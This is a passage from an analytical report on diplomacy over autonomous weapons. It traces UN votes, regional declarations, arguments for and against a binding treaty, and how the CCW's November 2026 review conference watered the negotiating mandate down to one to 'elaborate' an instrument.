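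Mali and Niger changed their positions. Both voted against the draft in the First Committee in November 2023. In the plenary that December, Mali voted against again and Niger abstained, and in December 2024 both voted in favour. The Freetown conference took place between the two plenary votes, but it is unclear whether either government sent a delegate. Madagascar and the United Arab Emirates also moved from abstaining to voting in favour without belonging to any of the three regional groups, so something other than the conference may explain the change. Mali and Niger did not break with a regional line in 2023, because West African states did not issue a common text until April 2024.

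Nicaragua belonged to the Ibero-American group that repeated the Belén text. It voted for the first resolution and joined the group's reply to the Secretary-General, but broke with its region by abstaining in the December 2024 vote. The largest loss of support that year, however, was in eastern Europe, where Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine went from voting in favour to abstaining.

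Argentina's position is less certain. It voted in favour in 2023 and 2024, but neither the United Nations catalogue entry for the December 2025 vote nor the campaign's figure for October 2026 shows which states were in favour. Argentina had moved away from its neighbours on other disarmament questions by then. In the autumn of 2025, Argentina, Israel and the United States cast the only three votes against a draft on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, according to the UN Secretariat's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). Votes on other subjects make a similar break over autonomous weapons plausible but do not establish it.

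Both resolutions would have passed in the plenary even if every country in Latin America, the Caribbean and ECOWAS had stayed away, by 117 votes to 3 in December 2023 and by 122 to 3 in 2024. The declarations therefore did not decide either vote. If they mattered, it was by helping to bring about the resolutions or by affecting what they contained.

### Austria, the 70 states and the UN

The idea of taking the issue to the General Assembly predated the declarations. Stop Killer Robots (2023) reports that the first resolution built on the 70-state statement of October 2022 and that a group of states from several regions developed the text, so the resolution was not simply a Latin American or Caribbean proposal.

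Austria did more than any other government to get the resolutions passed, so they cannot be credited mainly to the regional conferences. It put forward the 2023 draft with 42 co-sponsors, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), and the 2024 draft with 27. It also hosted the Vienna conference less than two weeks after the Freetown conference.

Austria had good reason to want the regions' help. It had sent an observer to Belén, so its diplomats knew months before the vote how much support a treaty had in Latin America and the Caribbean. The conferences also made it harder to dismiss the issue as a concern only of Europeans or campaigners. That was probably their main contribution, although no sponsor seems to have said publicly that the declarations changed the draft.

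The Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, are the other obvious influences on the resolutions. On 5 October 2023, less than four weeks before the First Committee's vote, they jointly asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. Computer Weekly covered the appeal in its report on the vote. The later resolutions reflect this appeal more clearly than any of the declarations, since the Assembly twice noted the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty but never noted that three regional conferences had made the same demand.

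The joint appeal and the declarations were connected, though. The ICRC and the UN had both urged the delegates at Belén to support a treaty. When Spoljaric Egger and Guterres made the appeal in October 2023, they could point to governments in two regions that already agreed with them.

Neither the appeals nor the declarations persuaded the Assembly to open negotiations. In August 2026, four months before the deadline, the UN and the Red Cross were still asking for binding rules, as The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The Assembly could draw attention to the subject and put it on the agenda each year, but it left the decision about a treaty to the CCW's members.

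## The case against a treaty, and the dispute over where to negotiate

Only a few governments oppose a binding treaty, and their reasons differ. Campaigners count about a dozen governments against and 130 in favour, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against the October 2026 resolution in the First Committee. Magnus Løvold writes a newsletter for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. India was not among the five, although it has long said a treaty would be premature.

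### Whether existing law is enough

The United States accepts that some autonomous weapons are unlawful, but says humanitarian law already prohibits them. In 2023 it joined several allies in proposing draft articles to the CCW. These listed weapons that no army may use, such as those designed to attack civilians, and precautions for using the rest. The sponsors meant to restate existing duties without adding new ones. The United States still largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a news site's summary of a Guardian report.

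Russia told the United Nations in 2024 that existing law applies fully to autonomous weapons and does not need adapting to them. Israel has argued in Geneva that people exercise judgement when they design a weapon, test it and plan an attack, so the weapon can remain under human control even if nobody approves the final strike.

One reply is that "existing law" varies from country to country. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions spells out the rule against excessive civilian harm and requires states to check that new weapons are lawful. Russia is a party, but the United States, India and Israel are not. Customary law still obliges all of them to protect civilians, and the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. But governments rarely publish these reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether two armies would reach the same conclusion about the same drone.

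Supporters also cite the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which changed what many armies did even though the law already prohibited indiscriminate attacks. This is a good reply if the new treaty goes beyond current law. If the treaty only prohibits weapons that nobody could use lawfully, the opponents are right that it would add little.

### Unsettled definitions

India's main objection is that states should not negotiate binding rules before they agree on what the rules cover. It also worries that a treaty could stigmatise technology with civilian uses and widen the gap between states that have it and states that don't. The West African delegates in Freetown shared the worry about unequal access but still wanted a treaty.

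Russia prefers a much narrower definition than the ICRC's, covering only fully autonomous systems that carry out missions with no involvement from an operator. Few weapons would qualify, since a person usually sets the target type and the area. The ICRC's definition would include some existing missile defences. A government therefore cannot know what it would be giving up under a treaty until it knows which definition the treaty uses.

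Treaty supporters reply that states settle definitions by negotiating, as they did for the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. Governments disagreed about which weapons endangered civilians, so during the talks delegates worked out an exclusion for weapons with fewer than ten bomblets, provided each bomblet meets a minimum weight, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic features to destroy or deactivate itself.

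The CCW's experts have also made some progress. Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that they agreed a "set of elements" for a possible instrument in September 2026, after US and Russian delegates had deleted or weakened widely supported provisions. The lack of an agreed definition is a real obstacle, but it is a weak reason to refuse negotiations, especially when a government making that argument has helped to keep the text vague.

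### Whether autonomy would spare civilians

The United States set out the humanitarian case for autonomy in *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a 2018 paper for the expert group. Munitions can deactivate themselves when they miss, software can warn commanders that civilians are nearby, and automated targeting can hit a military object more accurately than an unguided shell. A machine also does not need to fire first to protect itself. Israel makes a similar argument about precision, and Russia makes one about human error.

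This argument has some merit. The exclusion in the cluster munitions treaty is based partly on the same idea, that a bomblet which finds one target is less dangerous than one which explodes wherever it lands.

But most of these benefits do not require an army to give up human control. A treaty with prohibitions and regulations could allow self-deactivation, civilian warnings and even autonomous attacks on tanks, and still ban weapons whose effects nobody can predict. The benefits are a stronger argument against a ban on all autonomous weapons, which the three regional conferences did not ask for, and against the Caribbean proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people. That proposal would outlaw a precise anti-personnel drone however few bystanders it killed.

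Civilian deaths also depend on how many strikes an army makes, not only on the accuracy of each one. Suppose an army makes 100 drone strikes and kills civilians in 10 of them. Autonomous drones that halve the error rate would reduce that to 5. But if they are cheap enough for the army to make 300 strikes, civilians would die in 15. No published field data are good enough to show whether greater accuracy would outweigh the increase in strikes. Løvold refers to reports of civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine, which prove that the weapons can kill civilians but not that they do so more often than piloted ones.

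### The US political declaration

The United States launched its own alternative to a treaty, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in The Hague on 16 February 2023. It covers all military uses of AI, from logistics to targeting, and consists of promises about how armed forces will manage them. Governments that endorse the revised version of November 2023 agree to ten measures, which include reviewing the legality of their systems, putting senior officials in charge of high-risk ones, training users, testing systems throughout their life and building in ways to switch off those that behave in unintended ways.

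It bans nothing, so a state could endorse it and still buy an autonomous weapon that targets people, provided the state tested the weapon and trained its soldiers properly.

The arguments for the voluntary declaration are largely practical. Governments agreed on it within months, can revise it as technology changes, and do not need a legislature to ratify it. More than 50 have endorsed it. Armed forces may also be more open about their testing methods if they are not arguing over legal obligations.

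Treaty supporters answer that a government can abandon a voluntary promise whenever it becomes inconvenient. The declaration's history gives them some support, because the first version included a commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons and the revised version dropped it. The United States also changed its position, voting for the General Assembly's first resolution in 2023 and against the draft in October 2026, the same month the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

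Russia and China have not endorsed the American declaration, so it too is missing major powers, as opponents predict a treaty would be. States can endorse the declaration and still support binding rules, as Ireland, the Dominican Republic and Liberia have done.

### The CCW or a vote

Both sides have a reasonable point about where to negotiate. The CCW's parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, so a protocol that they accepted would cover many of the armies most likely to build and use autonomous weapons. Russia and India have argued that a separate process would duplicate the convention's work and weaken it.

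The drawback of negotiating within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is that any state can block an agreement. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, cites Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who writes that consensus "has gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement". The convention's record since the 1990s is poor. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) relays the Guardian's statement that it has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. This is true only if one excludes the 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war, which deals mainly with clearing up after the fighting.

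Negotiators could avoid the veto by moving to a conference called by the General Assembly that decides by vote, or to one organised by a group of willing governments. Either would be open to the Caribbean states that do not belong to the CCW. Russia could not block a treaty adopted this way, but like any other state, it would be bound only if it joined.

CARICOM has kept both options open. Its July 2023 workshop promoted membership of the CCW, while its declaration that September favoured the General Assembly and other inclusive forums. These positions are reasonably consistent, since joining the CCW would give a small state a seat in Geneva but would not remove the Russian veto.

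### What happened with mines, cluster bombs and nuclear weapons

States have left a consensus forum for a vote-based one before, or gone around the major powers altogether.

| Treaty | Route | Major states outside it | Recent withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Willing states, led by Canada, after CCW members failed to agree a ban in 1996 | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, effective between December 2025 and February 2026 |
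| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Willing states, led by Norway, after CCW members declined to start negotiations in 2006 | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel | Lithuania, effective March 2025 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Conference called by the General Assembly, decided by vote | All nine nuclear-armed states | None |

The mine treaty is the best evidence for negotiating outside the CCW. In October 1996 Canada invited governments to negotiate, and they adopted the text in less than a year. Parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The treaty also affected states that never joined. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines nearly stopped, and the United States hardly used them for three decades.

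The Mine Ban Treaty is also the best recent evidence against a treaty on autonomous weapons. Russia, which is not bound by it, has laid mines across much of Ukraine. In November 2024 the United States agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which is a party. The five states that withdrew all border Russia or its ally Belarus, and they said they could not safely give up a weapon that Russia was free to use. Four of them, the Baltic states and Poland, had already switched from supporting the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons to abstaining in December 2024. They would probably be wary of any treaty that Russia did not join.

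Still, more than 150 states remain in the mine treaty. The withdrawals suggest that a ban without the major powers is fragile on Russia's borders. They are less relevant to Latin America, the Caribbean or West Africa, where no government faces a comparable threat from a neighbour outside the treaty.

In 2011 the United States and others backed a weaker CCW protocol on cluster munitions that would have banned only those made before 1980. About 50 states refused it because it would have legitimised newer weapons that many of them had already banned. Treaty supporters can therefore also use the consensus rule to block a text, and they may need to if the CCW produces one on autonomous weapons that is worse than nothing.

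The treaty banning nuclear weapons is the least encouraging precedent. Elayne Whyte Gómez, a Costa Rican ambassador, presided over the negotiations, and 122 states voted for the text. No nuclear-armed state has joined it or given up a warhead because of it. Supporters value it for declaring the weapons illegitimate, but a treaty on autonomous weapons would have to do more than that to keep drones from gangs.

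Autonomous weapons are more like landmines than nuclear weapons because many countries can make them cheaply. But many generals in the 1990s thought their armies could manage without mines, whereas both sides in Ukraine want drones that keep flying when the enemy jams the radio link. An inspector can also recognise a mine, but may not be able to tell from the outside whether a drone needs a pilot. A treaty negotiated outside the CCW would probably attract many members quickly, but have less influence on countries that didn't join than the mine treaty did.

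Including the major powers is worth a lot if they are willing to accept limits. The CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers worked because the major powers were willing to accept it at a time when no army depended on such weapons. By late 2026, however, some armies had come to depend on drones.

### Geneva, 16–21 November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference was the best opportunity yet to begin negotiations within the convention, and Latin American diplomats did much of the preparatory work. Brazil, Mexico and Panama joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand in proposing 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end of that year. No Caribbean or West African state was among the seven. The proposal did not specify what the protocol should ban.

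On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee handling the issue, circulated a slower plan, with fifteen days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol at the end. The United States wanted five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Stanciuc, citing Politico, reports that France favoured a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Yet both countries had joined the call by 50 states on 22 October for a strict negotiating mandate.

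Support for a treaty was nonetheless broad. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the week, and Reuters, in Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), put the number at around 100. The campaign's figure of 130 counts supporters worldwide, so it need not conflict with the lower counts.

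Russia's first objection was that the European Union had "continued to abuse its status as an observer" by criticising the war in Ukraine. At two smaller CCW meetings the week before, Russia had demanded that observers speak only at the end of the day, and that their session stop if any state complained that they were being political. Ireland called this "a prospective veto". Panama, the United States and the United Kingdom also objected, so the opponents of a treaty were divided over the rules for observers. Neither meeting adopted an agenda.

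Russia blocked the agenda again when the review conference opened on Monday, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. Delegates continued in informal meetings closed to observers.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how Schialer's draft changed. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main provisions in square brackets, which mark disputed text, and had offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon the aim became a "framework protocol", a term nobody could quite explain. During the night it became a protocol again, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions (presumably still a protocol), and then one with binding and non-binding "elements".

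At about two in the morning, the text on the screen gave a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Supporters had by then given up any promise that the instrument would be binding. Reportedly, Russia still rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions was gone. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the treaty's supporters had softened their position because they feared leaving with nothing.

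Russia was the last holdout, so most reports blame it first. Løvold reasonably also blames the United States, which had worked against binding rules for months. But Russia rejected the two o'clock text, so it is impossible to know whether the United States would have accepted it.

The conference asked government experts to develop an instrument by consensus and report in 2028. The mandate neither mentions nor rules out a legally binding instrument.

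### Progress or collapse?

Accounts of the conference's result differ sharply. The Chinese headline of Sputnik's *各国同意两年内制定监管致命自主武器协议* (2026), a report from Russian state media, says that states have agreed to draw up an agreement regulating lethal autonomous weapons within two years. The Guardian reported that the treaty talks had collapsed. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, and the UN's disarmament chief, Nakamitsu, both called the outcome a significant achievement, though the Associated Press reports that Nakamitsu also described the glass as "half full or half empty".

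"Collapse" accurately describes the attempt to start treaty negotiations, but not the conference, which adopted a new mandate. The previous mandate, which expired in 2026, was for experts to produce only *elements* of an instrument. The new one is for them to produce the instrument itself, and it continues the talks with a date attached. This is a small advance on paper, but a clear defeat when measured against the two proposals that Latin American diplomats had helped put forward.

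Sputnik's version is the more misleading of the two. States agreed to work on a text, and any of them can still reject it or insist that it be voluntary. Sputnik also quotes Thöni as saying that the work would identify which weapons humanitarian law prohibits and which ones states could regulate. This is his own description of the task. It resembles the two-tier model in the regional declarations, but Russia had just had the words "prohibitions and restrictions" removed from the mandate.

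The loss of "negotiate" matters somewhat less than campaigners suggest. Even under Schialer's original draft, Russia could have taken part in two years of negotiations and then refused the protocol. But refusing a finished treaty that most other governments supported would have been harder to defend in public than objecting to the word "negotiate" at 3:30 a.m.
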